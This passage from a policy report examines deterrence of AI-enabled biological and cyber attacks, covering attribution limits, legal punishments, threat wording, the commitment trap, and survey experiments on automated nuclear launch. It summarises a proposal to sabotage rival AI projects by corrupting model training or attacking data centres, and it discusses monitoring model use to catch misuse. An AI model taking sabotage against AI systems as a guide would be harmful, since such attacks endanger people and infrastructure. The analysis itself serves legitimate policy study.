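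That result is encouraging for a research tool, but a government should not quote it as the chance of catching an attacker. The system can recognise only laboratories whose work is in its training data. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that laboratories handling the most dangerous pathogens are largely missing from public collections, and they estimate that covering them would take 10 to 100 times as much data. If the culprit's laboratory is missing, a system forced to choose will name an innocent one. Even a correct answer identifies only where someone made or modified the DNA, and someone else may have released it.

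IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, funded much of the early work through its Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators (FELIX) programme. FELIX showed that matching engineered organisms to laboratories was feasible, but the government has not turned it into an operational service. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to fund one, with a national library of engineering signatures and links to police and intelligence databases. They want this done soon because AI might also help people disguise a pathogen's origin.

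Their inventory suggests how far an American statement about attribution can go today.

| Capability | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rapidly detect existing pathogens in people, animals, plants and the environment | Exists in fragments; poorly funded |
| Recognise signs of laboratory or AI-enabled creation | Early research; doubtful for agents designed entirely by AI |
| Identify unusual signatures that match no known pathogen | Does not exist as a national capability |
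| Combine health, farming, police and intelligence data quickly | Does not exist |
| Obtain samples and data from other countries | "Rapidly degrading" after the US left the World Health Organization and withdrew staff abroad |

A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is more optimistic, reporting that the technologies needed for strong deterrence and defence are now largely available, though nobody has joined them into a system (CGSR, 2026). This is mostly compatible with the Belfer inventory, which covers working national services rather than separate technologies. But the doubts the inventory raises about fully AI-designed agents are scientific as well as organisational. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense also thinks the United States is "still not fully ready" to determine responsibility for the next attack, according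 to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

International help with investigating an attack is limited. Under a mechanism dating from 1987, the UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that the UN has never used the mechanism for a biological attack and lacks the standing technical capacity to investigate one.

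The US government could honestly state that it will investigate any suspicious outbreak and is investing in the tools to trace it, but it could not yet promise to identify whoever is responsible.

### Attribution after a cyberattack

Cyber investigators compare an intruder's malicious code, servers, working hours and targets. Intelligence agencies may also have intercepted messages or broken into the attacker's computers. An agency can therefore be almost certain who was responsible but unable to explain how it knows, because doing so would show the attacker how to shut the agency out.

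In December 2014, less than a month after the hack of Sony Pictures came to light, the FBI blamed North Korea. It published a short summary of its evidence, but some security researchers were not convinced. In Britain's view, governments can lawfully make such accusations without publishing their evidence, though others may still doubt them.

Attackers can also plant public clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code that seemed to point to North Korean hackers. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The indictment named them and described the operation in detail, which is about as much as outsiders can expect to see.

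A statement that covers both biological and cyber attacks should not promise the same standard of public proof for each. After an outbreak, scientists may be able to publish the pathogen's whole genome for foreign laboratories to check, yet still not know who released it. After a cyberattack, the government may know who was responsible but be able to publish little of its evidence.

AI could make cyberattacks harder to attribute if many attackers use the same models and their code no longer shows their individual habits. It may also create new evidence, since a commercial provider might have kept records of the account used to generate the code.

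### Who decides, and how many people help them

Officials have to act on uncertain findings, and their agencies have conflicting aims. During an outbreak, police want to preserve samples as evidence, while health officials want to share them so that others can develop treatments. A US protocol calls for health, security and defence officials to meet at once and settle such conflicts. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues find that no single federal authority oversees this system and that it has depended on senior White House staff and experienced civil servants.

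Many of those people have left. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) cites three former officials who said the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of President Biden's term. After President Trump returned, at times nobody worked on it exclusively, and the administration broke up teams at the Department of Homeland Security and the office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed*. *NIAID Staffers Ordered to Remove Biodefense, Pandemic Preparedness Language on Website* (Van Beusekom, 2026) reports that the office that coordinates pandemic preparedness was idle from June 2025 and that the National Institutes of Health had lost about a fifth of its workforce by February 2026.

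The administration has since begun to rebuild. The New Republic's *Trump’s Pandemic Preparedness Team Is Just One Person* reports that it appointed Sara Brenner in July to the pandemic office, where she was the only employee, and that Rachel Idowu has become director of bioresponse at the National Security Council. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* reports that OpenAI has briefed the White House and about six agencies on biological threats. A White House spokesperson called the administration's commitment "clear and ongoing". But KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still lists the post of US coordinator for global health security as vacant.

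The comparison with 30 staff comes from former officials, including Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, Biden's homeland security adviser, and some of them may be defending their own work. The figures also cover only the White House, though many other parts of the government handle biological threats. Still, the administration's own appointments suggest that it saw a gap. A handful of officials can convene the right people, but they would struggle to run regular exercises with the states, keep plans up to date and manage a crisis all at once. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) recommended in September that Trump restore White House capacity and update national strategies.

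Cyber defence has been through a similar cycle of staff losses and rehiring. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government and private networks, had nearly 1,000 fewer employees in November than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. The White House says the agency has added more than 200 people and expects to hire over 400 more. Even if none of them were already in the November count, the agency would still be nearly 400 short of its earlier size. The White House is also reorganising its cyber teams but gave no completion date, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*.

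A government can save time by deciding some questions in advance. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. For example, a government could decide how strong the evidence must be before it expels diplomats, and who may approve the expulsion if the head of government is ill.

### Punishments and their legal limits

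Most punishments need less agreement than a military response but more evidence than a public accusation. The table uses US law as its main example, so a drafter elsewhere would need to find the local equivalents.

| Option | Main legal authority | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | US law makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to help others do so, with a maximum sentence of life; separate laws cover chemical weapons and hacking | Prosecutors need the suspect in custody and proof beyond reasonable doubt; a question to a chatbot is seldom enough |
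| Sanctions | The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets over a foreign threat; a 1991 law requires sanctions on states found to have used chemical or biological weapons | The 1991 law punishes use, not development; little effect on a target with no money or trade within reach; EU sanctions need all members to agree |
| Export controls | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government restrict sensitive goods and technology | Cannot retrieve what the target already has; generally do not cover openly published software |
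| Cyber operations | Congress has authorised military cyber operations; covert action by intelligence agencies needs a presidential finding | May need access prepared long before; can damage computers in third countries; cannot erase copied files or knowledge |
| Military force | The UN Charter recognises self-defence against an armed attack; US presidents also rely on their constitutional powers | Must be necessary and proportionate; building a weapon is not by itself an armed attack; US law limits action without approval from Congress |

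Throughout the table, the responses a government can carry out depend on whether a weapon is being developed or has been used. Criminal law covers development well but works only against people whom police can arrest. International law gives a government a much stronger case for force after an attack than before one. Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but imminence is hard to show for a biological programme with a civilian explanation. A believable statement directed at a foreign state that is only developing a weapon will usually threaten sanctions, export controls and exposure.

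The options also work at different speeds. A government can freeze a bank account within days of a decision, whereas a trial may take years. If a statement promises a "swift" response, its author should check which of these measures could be swift.

The 1991 law deserves more attention from drafters because it limits the president's freedom to do nothing. Once the executive branch has persuasive information that a state may have used such weapons, the president has 60 days to decide whether it did. If the president decides that it did, a first set of sanctions follows, and more are added after three months unless the state meets certain conditions. The president can waive the sanctions, but anyone can still read in advance what is supposed to happen.

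### Making an attack less worthwhile

Punishment works poorly against attackers nobody can identify, so two large American studies in August 2026 recommended a broader approach. RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (2026) sets out nine mitigations.

Three of the nine measures limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, through safeguards for open models, managed access programmes and secure platforms for sensitive systems. One expands screening of customers and orders for materials such as synthetic DNA. Two are meant to detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments. The remaining three are meant to deter attacks through early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks.

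RAND designed the strategy for catastrophes at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, so it does not fully cover a small poisoning. Its layers suit different attackers. Limits on information and materials might stop a person working alone. A state can often get round those limits, but it is more likely to worry about exposure or failure.

Some mitigations will take years to build, and RAND warns that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) raises the objection that limits on biological data could also slow medical research. Guerra's answer is tiered access, which would let legitimate scientists use the most sensitive data. That could work if someone can verify researchers quickly, including those at small or foreign institutions. Screening is already moving ahead, and the US government has imposed new rules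 on ordering synthetic DNA.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues go further and make the case for deterrence by resilience. They argue that threats of punishment and denial are increasingly insufficient as more people gain access to biological tools. They propose a national monitoring system, standing arrangements for clinical trials, and a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on in an emergency, much as it can call on commercial airliners to carry troops.

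Much of this, like denial, works without attribution, and a government can justify the cost even if no attack comes. But the proposal has weaknesses as a basis for a public statement.

The Group of 7 has endorsed a goal of having a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a dangerous pathogen. Coller, in *We Aren’t Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, objects that this target assumes a natural outbreak that starts in one place. The first sign of an engineered pathogen may be sick patients, and it could have spread worldwide by day 100. Coller wants a permanent version of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that paid for COVID-19 vaccine factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. His objection is a reason to build faster defences, but it also means that no government should promise today to contain any engineered outbreak.

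Some attackers may also be satisfied with limited damage. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people but frightened people across the country and closed government buildings. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues themselves describe attacks meant to spread fear or disrupt an economy. Good hospitals would reduce deaths in such an attack but might not reduce the panic.

The largest problem is that much of the system does not exist yet. The reserve, the monitoring network and the operational successor to FELIX are recommendations, and Congress would have to fund most of them. Until it does, a government's claim to be resilient is likely to be disbelieved, just as an empty threat would be, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning about advertising weak defences applies.

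### A checklist for each promise

For each promise in the statement, the drafter can identify the person who would have to keep it. If nobody can answer the question in the last column, the drafter should narrow or postpone the promise.

| Promised response | Capability it needs | Question to ask before publishing |
|---|---|---|
| "We will suspend anyone who misuses our model" | A model on the developer's own servers; monitoring; account linking; reviewers | What share of flags is right, and how quickly do reviewers reach them? |
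| "We will report dangerous users" | A clear test for reporting; stored records; an agency ready to receive cases | Who answers at the agency, and what will they do with a user in another country? |
| "We will withdraw a dangerous model" | Sole control of the weights | Has anyone outside the company ever had a copy? |
| "We will find out who did it" | Early samples; monitoring data; reference sequences; intelligence; an official in charge | How long did the last realistic exercise take, and was the answer right? |
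| "We will publish the evidence" | Findings that do not expose secret sources | Which agency must agree, and has it done so before? |
| "We will prosecute" | A law covering the act; evidence a court will accept; a way to arrest the suspect | Does the law cover preparation, or only an attack? |
| "We will impose sanctions" | Legal authority; enough evidence for a finding; a target with something to lose | Will allies join, and what would end the sanctions? |
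| "We will cut off supplies" | Control over something the target still needs | Can the target buy it elsewhere or download it? |
| "We will respond by cyber means" | Legal authority; existing access to the target's systems | Would the operation still work if the target changed its systems tomorrow? |
| "We reserve the right to use force" | An armed attack; confident attribution; forces with a suitable plan; approval at the top | Would the head of government really choose this option? |
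| "We will contain an outbreak" | Early detection; tests, treatments and vaccines; spare factory and hospital capacity | How many people could be ill before the first treatment arrives? |
| "Legitimate researchers will keep their access" | Quick identity checks; trained reviewers; an appeals process | How long does an honest scientist wait after a wrong refusal? |

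## Choosing the line and the wording

Once drafters know which promises the speaker can keep, they have to describe the act that will trigger those promises. They have to decide whether to mention AI, how early in a weapon's development to draw the line, and how much to reveal about the response.

### Whether to mention AI

An effects-based statement, like most existing nuclear and cyber threats, specifies the harm but not the means. If the statement also makes the use of AI a condition, the speaker has one more thing to prove. Suppose a group releases a modified virus. Investigators find that its members asked a chatbot some questions, ran a protein-design model once and took everything else from published papers. Whether AI "enabled" the weapon depends on what the group could have done without it, and nobody can rerun the project to find out. A state accused of sponsoring the group could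 argue that the AI contributed almost nothing. If the group ran an open-weight model on its own computers, investigators may have no record of what the group asked. AI-specific wording also suggests that the speaker would object less to the same virus if its makers had used only a library.

Effects-based wording has gaps too. It gives no guidance on whether an AI developer should keep records of a suspicious conversation, or what a DNA supplier should do with a sequence that a model designed. It also can't cover weapons development, because an unused weapon has had no effect. For development, the drafter needs a test of purpose like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans work on agents that have no peaceful justification.

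The sentences in this table are invented.

| Approach | Hypothetical wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a condition | "We will sanction any state that uses AI to develop a biological weapon." | The speaker has to prove what the AI contributed |
| Effects only | "We will respond to any deliberate biological attack, whatever the means." | Omits development; gives developers and suppliers no guidance |
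| AI as an example | "We will sanction any state that develops a biological weapon by any means, including with the help of AI." | Developers' duties need a separate text |

Mentioning AI as an example is usually the best choice for a government. The government shows that it has considered AI, but an accused state gains nothing by disputing how much the AI helped. The government can then set out the duties of developers and suppliers separately. It can safely name AI in those duties because they require a company that sees a warning sign to take steps such as keeping the records and calling a named agency, and nobody has to measure how much the model helped.

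An AI company has authority only over its own models and accounts, so its statement has to be about AI. It can still avoid disputes over how much its model contributed to a weapon if it bans the attempt, so that a user who asks for help with a weapon breaks the rules even if the answer is useless.

### Where to draw the line

A government can draw its line at research, at the acquisition of materials, at preparation for an attack, or at use. An earlier line leaves more time to stop the weapon, but the government will have weaker evidence that the work it has found is for a weapon.

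| Stage | What an outsider might see | Innocent explanation | Response that fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Questions to AI models; experiments on how a pathogen spreads | Vaccine research; outbreak forecasting | Refusal by the provider; a request for an explanation |
| Acquisition | Orders for DNA, samples or equipment | Ordinary laboratory supply | Refused orders; police inquiries; export controls |
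| Preparation | Production in quantity; work on delivery | Vaccine manufacture; agricultural spraying | Prosecution; sanctions; public exposure |
| Use | Unusual illness; a claim of responsibility | Natural outbreak; laboratory accident | Anything lawful, once attribution is strong enough |

Every stage has an innocent explanation because biology is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge and equipment serve peaceful and hostile purposes. Tristan Volpe, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, places biotechnology in a "dead zone" for verifiable arms control because civilian and military work are closely integrated and hard for outsiders to tell apart. Inspectors would therefore have to visit a great many ordinary laboratories.

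The remaining difference between vaccine research and weapons research is often what the researchers intend. Nathan Paxton, the collection's editor, finds that biosecurity specialists have no very effective way to tell what a state intends. A line drawn early in weapons development could also catch governments that would have stopped on their own. In the Carus study of countries suspected of seeking biological weapons, three had considered a programme and gone no further.

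A drafter who wants an early line can tie it to concealment, which is easier to observe than intent. Examples include buying through front companies, giving a supplier a false identity, hiding a laboratory that the state should have declared, and refusing to answer questions about it. Concealment is a poor trigger for force because it doesn't prove that someone is building a weapon, and some researchers conceal their work to protect a patent. But it is a reasonable trigger for questions and delayed shipments, because an honest laboratory can usually clear up the suspicion with little effort.

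One statement can therefore contain several lines, each with its own response. A single early line with a severe penalty would require the speaker to punish people on evidence that also fits vaccine research.

### A threat to sabotage AI projects

The line can be drawn even earlier, at the building of a powerful AI system that might later help with weapons. The best-known proposal of this kind is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", a situation in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training and escalate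 to physical attacks on data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected to lose whatever it built.

Critics dispute where the line is. A bid for dominance has no visible starting point, and a data centre that trains a commercial assistant may look like one that trains a far more dangerous system. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that rivals could misjudge each other's progress because they would rely on signs such as chips and buildings, which may not reveal an advance in algorithms. A state could then attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

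They also dispute whether anyone could carry out the threat. Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack and uses weapons that everyone expects to work. A saboteur has to find the project and disable it before it succeeds, and the owner can make this harder by spreading the work over several sites and keeping copies of the model elsewhere.

Supporters can reply that the largest data centres are hard to hide, that intelligence agencies would probably learn something about a huge national project, and that even a delay might be worthwhile. These are fair points about capability, but they don't settle where the line is. Announcing the threat could also make sabotage harder, because a state that expects it has good reason to hide its project and harden its buildings.

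### Calculated ambiguity in the Gulf War

The statement can be vague or precise about the response, however the drafter defines the act. William Perry, the US defence secretary, defended vagueness in 1996, saying that the United States chose not to specify its response to a chemical attack but that it would be "absolutely overwhelming". His successor, William Cohen, said in 1998 that ambiguity about nuclear weapons kept potential attackers unsure. Supporters of this ambiguity also pointed out that the United States had given up chemical and biological weapons and so could not reply in kind.

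Their favourite example was the 1991 Gulf War. *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan, 2000) reconstructs the episode from memoirs and interviews. In December 1990, President George H. W. Bush privately decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical or biological ones. On 9 January 1991 he wrote to Saddam Hussein that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" for unconscionable acts. Secretary of State James Baker told Iraq's foreign minister that the United States would remove Iraq's government if it used chemical or biological weapons. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that nuclear retaliation was possible.

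Iraq had chemical and biological weapons during the 1991 Gulf War but didn't use them. Its former head of military intelligence later said that Saddam had expected a nuclear response if he did, and Iraqi officials gave UN inspectors a similar explanation in 1995. On this account, the fear of nuclear retaliation helped deter Iraq, even though Bush never intended to use nuclear weapons.

Sagan gives three reasons for doubting the Iraqi accounts. Saddam gained sympathy abroad by presenting Iraq as a victim of nuclear threats. At home, saying he had spared his people a nuclear attack made him look better than saying he had feared for his own position. And Bush's letter also warned against terrorism and the destruction of Kuwait's oil installations, yet Saddam ordered terrorist attacks and Iraqi forces set fire to the oil fields.

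The last reason is the strongest, since the same letter failed to prevent two of the three acts it named. Saddam may have thought Bush cared more about chemical and biological weapons, but Baker's clear threat to remove him could explain his restraint as well as the nuclear hint could. Nobody can separate the effects of the two threats, because there is only one case and both were made in it.

The episode also shows how hard it is to keep a government's position ambiguous. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American forces, said that if Saddam used weapons of mass destruction, the rules of the campaign would probably change. A Marine Corps commander promised "something worse, something terrible" and later admitted that he had made it up. Vice President Dan Quayle weakened the threat by saying he couldn't imagine Bush choosing nuclear weapons, then returned to the official line.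 A government that chooses vague wording therefore needs to agree in advance what its generals and ministers will say when journalists ask what it means.

Because the memoirs revealed that Bush had been bluffing about nuclear weapons, Sagan expected later presidents to feel pressure to be more explicit, so that their hints would not look like another bluff.

### The commitment trap

Sagan's main objection to nuclear hints is that they may make a leader more likely to use nuclear weapons if deterrence fails. He lists five things that determine whether a threat is credible: the interests at stake, the military drawbacks of carrying it out, the leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of the response, and the damage to the leader's reputation from backing down after making the threat. A rival can estimate the first four before any declaration, so a declaration should change only the fifth,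 by making it more embarrassing to do nothing. That added pressure to act is why the threat deters, but the pressure remains if deterrence fails.

If q is the chance of a biological attack and f is the chance that the government then retaliates with nuclear weapons, the overall chance of nuclear retaliation is q × f.

| | Chance of attack, q | Chance of retaliation after an attack, f | Overall chance of nuclear retaliation |
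|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear threat | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Nuclear threat | 4% | 50% | 2% |

The threat prevents more than half of the attacks but doubles the chance of nuclear use. To avoid raising that chance, it would have to cut the risk of attack to 2 percent. Someone who thinks a biological attack would be nearly as bad as nuclear retaliation might accept this trade-off. Sagan does not, partly because he expects nuclear threats to encourage other countries to build nuclear weapons and partly because he thinks the threats could lead to chemical or biological use by accident or after a false warning. He wants the United States to promise prompt and devastating conventional retaliation instead. In a later exchange of letters, *Correspondence*, he noted that some American leaders had gone from saying the United States might use nuclear weapons to saying it would.

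His best evidence for the trap comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962, President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When American intelligence found the missiles in October, Kennedy told his advisers that he wished he had said he didn't care. Because he had said he would not allow them, he believed that doing nothing would increase the risks. The warning pushed him to act, but it had not specified a response, so he could choose a naval quarantine over an air attack. His staff had drafted speeches for both.

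*The “Commitment Trap” Revisited* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) tested the domestic part of the argument on 1,000 US citizens. In its scenario, North Korea carries out a chemical attack despite a warning from the US president. Respondents disapproved when the president backed down from an explicit nuclear threat, but did not punish a president who backed down from an ambiguous one. The president lost more support by ordering a nuclear strike than by being caught bluffing.

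This is good evidence that American voters would tolerate a retreat from a vague threat. It does not rule out the trap, because a president may worry more about foreign governments than about voters, as Kennedy apparently did, or may misjudge what voters want. Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, still proposed that the United States replace calculated ambiguity.

An AI-enabled attack could make the trap worse. Kennedy had photographs of the missiles and knew who had put them there. But after an outbreak, the public may demand the promised response weeks before scientists can say whether anyone caused it. A drafter can reduce that pressure by promising an investigation and making any punishment depend on its findings.

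### What happened when researchers varied the threat

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) directly compared vague and explicit nuclear threats and also tested a threat that a computer would carry out. They asked people in Britain to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, and tested whether being the target of such a threat would make them less willing to defend an ally.

All respondents first read an ambiguous threat, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia and adds only that Russia's radar and satellites could detect such an attack. They then read an explicit threat, in which Russia would immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In the non-automated version, Putin keeps the final decision on whether to launch. In the automated version, an AI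 system launches the weapon if Russian sensors detect that NATO has crossed the line.

In the first public study, conducted in September 2023, Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 UK citizens and gave each explicit version of the threat to about 400 of them. After the ambiguous threat, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent.

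Automation made the threat even more credible. Respondents who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the version in which Putin decides. Of those who read the automated version, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with about 11 percent of the other group.

One version of the first survey stated bluntly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence and its counterpart in the other version for their second public study, which surveyed about 1,060 people in February 2024. Automation still made the threat more credible, but no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to cross the line.

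In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read all three threats as worded in the second study. The table shows their average answers.

| | Ambiguous | Explicit, non-automated | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

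Explicit threats had a statistically significant but much smaller effect on MPs than on the public. MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more credible than the non-automated one, yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain how a machine would behave, or may have thought backing down from one would be easier to justify.

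**Drawbacks for the threatener.** In the public studies, explicit threats made Russia seem more dangerous, increased support for a significant rise in British defence spending, and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not make these reactions significantly stronger in the first study, perhaps because any explicit threat had already alarmed people. It did raise the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 percentage points among the public, though not significantly among MPs. Fear of an accident may strengthen a threat, but an actual accident would be a catastrophe for the threatener too. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building an automated system.

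The journal version, *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), presents the research as a comparison of automated and non-automated threats, so the findings on ambiguity rest mainly on the 2025 preprint.

The versions behind those findings also differ in more than wording. In both explicit versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, while the ambiguous version includes no such confirmation. Respondents who became more worried may therefore have been reacting to the preparations as much as to the words. Governments also watch for preparations. The Nautilus Institute's *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century* reports that most of Russia's so-called nuclear threats between February 2022 and the end of 2024 came without any change in the status of its nuclear forces. The exception it describes, in the autumn of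 2022, stood out because public and secret evidence suggested that the Russian military was preparing for possible nuclear use.

A survey experiment also cannot show what people would do in a real crisis, when they would have allies to consult, conflicting reports to weigh and perhaps relatives in the target area. It measures the effect of reading a threat once, but real threats may lose force with repetition. The scenario also leaves out the main difficulty with AI-enabled weapons, which is that listeners may doubt a government's ability to detect a weapons programme or identify an attacker. Respondents knew that Russia has nuclear weapons and could see NATO's aircraft, so the results do not show whether explicit wording would help a government whose abilities are in doubt. A precise threat might even draw attention to the missing capability.

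### A secret framework and a short public text

A government can set out its policy precisely in private while publishing only a brief statement. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend this for the United States in *AI Security Priorities*. They interviewed specialists in AI, cybersecurity and national security, then held a workshop whose 14 participants rated a national AI deterrence strategy as the most important priority they considered. The strategy concerns the theft and sabotage of American AI systems, including attacks on data centres and the theft of model weights. It does not cover people who use AI to make weapons, but its design could be adapted to them.

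The design pairs a detailed, largely classified framework with a short public statement. The framework would guide officials from several departments in deciding how to respond. It would relate each kind of hostile act to a level of response and set out how to act on an attribution that the accused state disputes. The government would derive the public statement from the framework, and the statement would tell adversaries which acts will have consequences but be deliberately less specific. Gekker and colleagues don't want a rigid public list that matches each act to a penalty, because real incidents may not fit the categories.

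Writing the secret framework first forces the departments to settle their disagreements before the public hears a promise. It also reduces the risk that public hints will go further than the private decision, as Bush's did in 1991. But outsiders cannot see the framework, so a government that never wrote one could publish the same short text. A government could partly solve this by disclosing that the framework exists, which office maintains it and when officials last rehearsed it, and by showing the full document to close allies and a committee of legislators.

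Gekker and colleagues also warn that a public statement can advertise weakness. If a government announces that certain AI systems are strategic assets, it tells foreign intelligence services what is worth stealing and may suggest that those systems are poorly protected. A government would make the same mistake with AI-enabled weapons if it named the pathogen or the type of AI model that worries it most. The public text can refer to biological weapons in general and leave the worst cases to the classified framework.

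### Three statements and one incident

The following statements and the incident are invented. Each statement comes from the government of a fictional Country A.

**Vague:** "We take the misuse of AI to develop or use weapons extremely seriously. Those responsible will face grave consequences."

A **graduated** declaration could read, "No one may develop or use a biological weapon by any means, including with the help of AI. If we have credible evidence that a state is doing so, we will ask it to explain and will consult our partners. If it does not give a satisfactory explanation, we will restrict exports to the institutions involved. If we conclude that it has developed or used such a weapon, we will impose sanctions, and after an attack we will consider every lawful response. We will lift restrictions on a state that shows it has stopped."

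An explicit declaration could read, "If a state uses AI to develop a biological weapon, we will end all trade with it within 30 days. If it uses the weapon, we will destroy the laboratory that made it."

In the incident, 60 people in a port city in Country A develop an unusual pneumonia and nine die. After 12 days, scientists find signs that someone engineered the virus. An AI company reports that five months earlier, an account that apparently belonged to a state institute in Country B asked its model related questions. Intelligence agencies estimate a 60 percent chance that the institute made the virus, but can't tell whether anyone released it on purpose. Country B says that the institute studies vaccines and that someone stole its account.

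| Statement | What Country A has to do in the first month | If Country B is innocent | If Country B is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Nothing definite | Little harm, unless officials improvise threats | Country B may conclude that the words were empty |
| Graduated | Ask for an explanation; restrict exports if the answer is unsatisfactory | Some embarrassment and delayed shipments | Country B faces early pressure but can play for time |
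| Explicit | End all trade or explain why the condition is not met | Serious and unjustified economic damage | A heavy penalty, if Country A carries it out |

The vague statement leaves Country A free to wait for better evidence. But ministers will have to explain what "grave consequences" means while people are dying, and their improvised answers could commit the country to more than the statement did. The statement also refers only to the misuse of AI, so Country B can argue that its scientists used the chatbot legitimately and that the statement does not apply.

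Under the explicit statement, officials must first establish that the institute was developing a weapon and that AI helped. It doesn't specify how sure they must be, or whether the 30 days start with the outbreak, the company's report or the official finding. If they act on the current estimate, there is a 40 percent chance that the institute did not make the virus. If they wait, other states may conclude that the deadline meant nothing. The threat to destroy the laboratory is no easier to apply, because nobody knows whether the release was deliberate.

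The graduated statement fits this evidence best. An engineered virus and a suspicious account are enough to justify questions, and Country A can withdraw a question with little harm if its suspicion turns out to be wrong. The statement's main drawback is that a guilty state can read the first steps in advance and may decide that one deniable attack will bring only letters and delayed shipments. The terms "credible evidence" and "satisfactory explanation" also let a reluctant government do nothing.

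Country A could limit that leeway by setting a deadline for the step that needs the least proof. For example, it could promise to request an explanation within seven days of finding signs of engineering and a possible link to a foreign institution. The classified framework could specify how confident officials must be before they restrict exports, impose sanctions or consider force.

Explicit wording suits a speaker that can detect a breach itself and controls the whole response. An AI company could promise to suspend an account within an hour of a trained reviewer confirming a request for help with a biological weapon, because it has a record of the conversation and runs the service. Country A has neither advantage in this incident, since most of the evidence about the institute is in Country B.

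## Acting when the line may have been crossed

Evidence of a breach usually arrives in pieces, and someone has to decide what to do before all of it is in. The speaker has to confirm that the event happened and falls within its statement, work out who was responsible, choose between a public and a private response, act, and explain the decision. Assigning each decision to a named official in advance helps, because a public promise creates pressure to skip the early steps.

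### How sure to be before acting

The steps need not come in that order. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how the company handles misuse, lists attribution before the ban but commits the company to it only "where the evidence allows". A company can close an account without knowing who owns it, but a government must identify who is responsible before imposing sanctions.

The confidence a speaker needs depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the chance that the suspicion is correct, G the harm the response would prevent if it is, and W the harm the response would do if it is not. Acting is better than doing nothing when p·G is greater than (1 − p)·W, which means that

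p > W / (W + G)

The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Response | Harm prevented if right, G | Harm done if wrong, W | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Restrict exports to an institute | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Bomb a laboratory | 20 | 80 | 80% |

A company can reasonably suspend a scientist on slight evidence because a wrongly suspended scientist loses some time, whereas a mistaken air strike could kill people and start a war. The confidence needed also depends on whether the response works. If a banned user can return within days, the ban might prevent only 2 units of harm, and the company would need 33 percent confidence to justify it.

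The rule leaves out the option of waiting. Closing an account may interrupt dangerous work, but it also stops investigators from watching that work. The rule also ignores reputation. If failing to respond invites later attacks, G should include the harm from those attacks, though researchers disagree about how often failing to respond has this effect.

A private response works well when the evidence is weak, because it protects sources and lets an accused government explain itself or stop without humiliation. A public response warns other possible victims and shows other attackers that the responding government acts against attacks. That government can also start privately, set a deadline and publish its evidence if it gets no satisfactory answer.

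### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Barack Obama said it would change his calculus if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He did not say how many weapons that meant or how he would respond. Small attacks followed, and in June 2013 the White House concluded that Bashar al-Assad's government had used the nerve agent sarin. Obama responded by increasing military support for the rebels.

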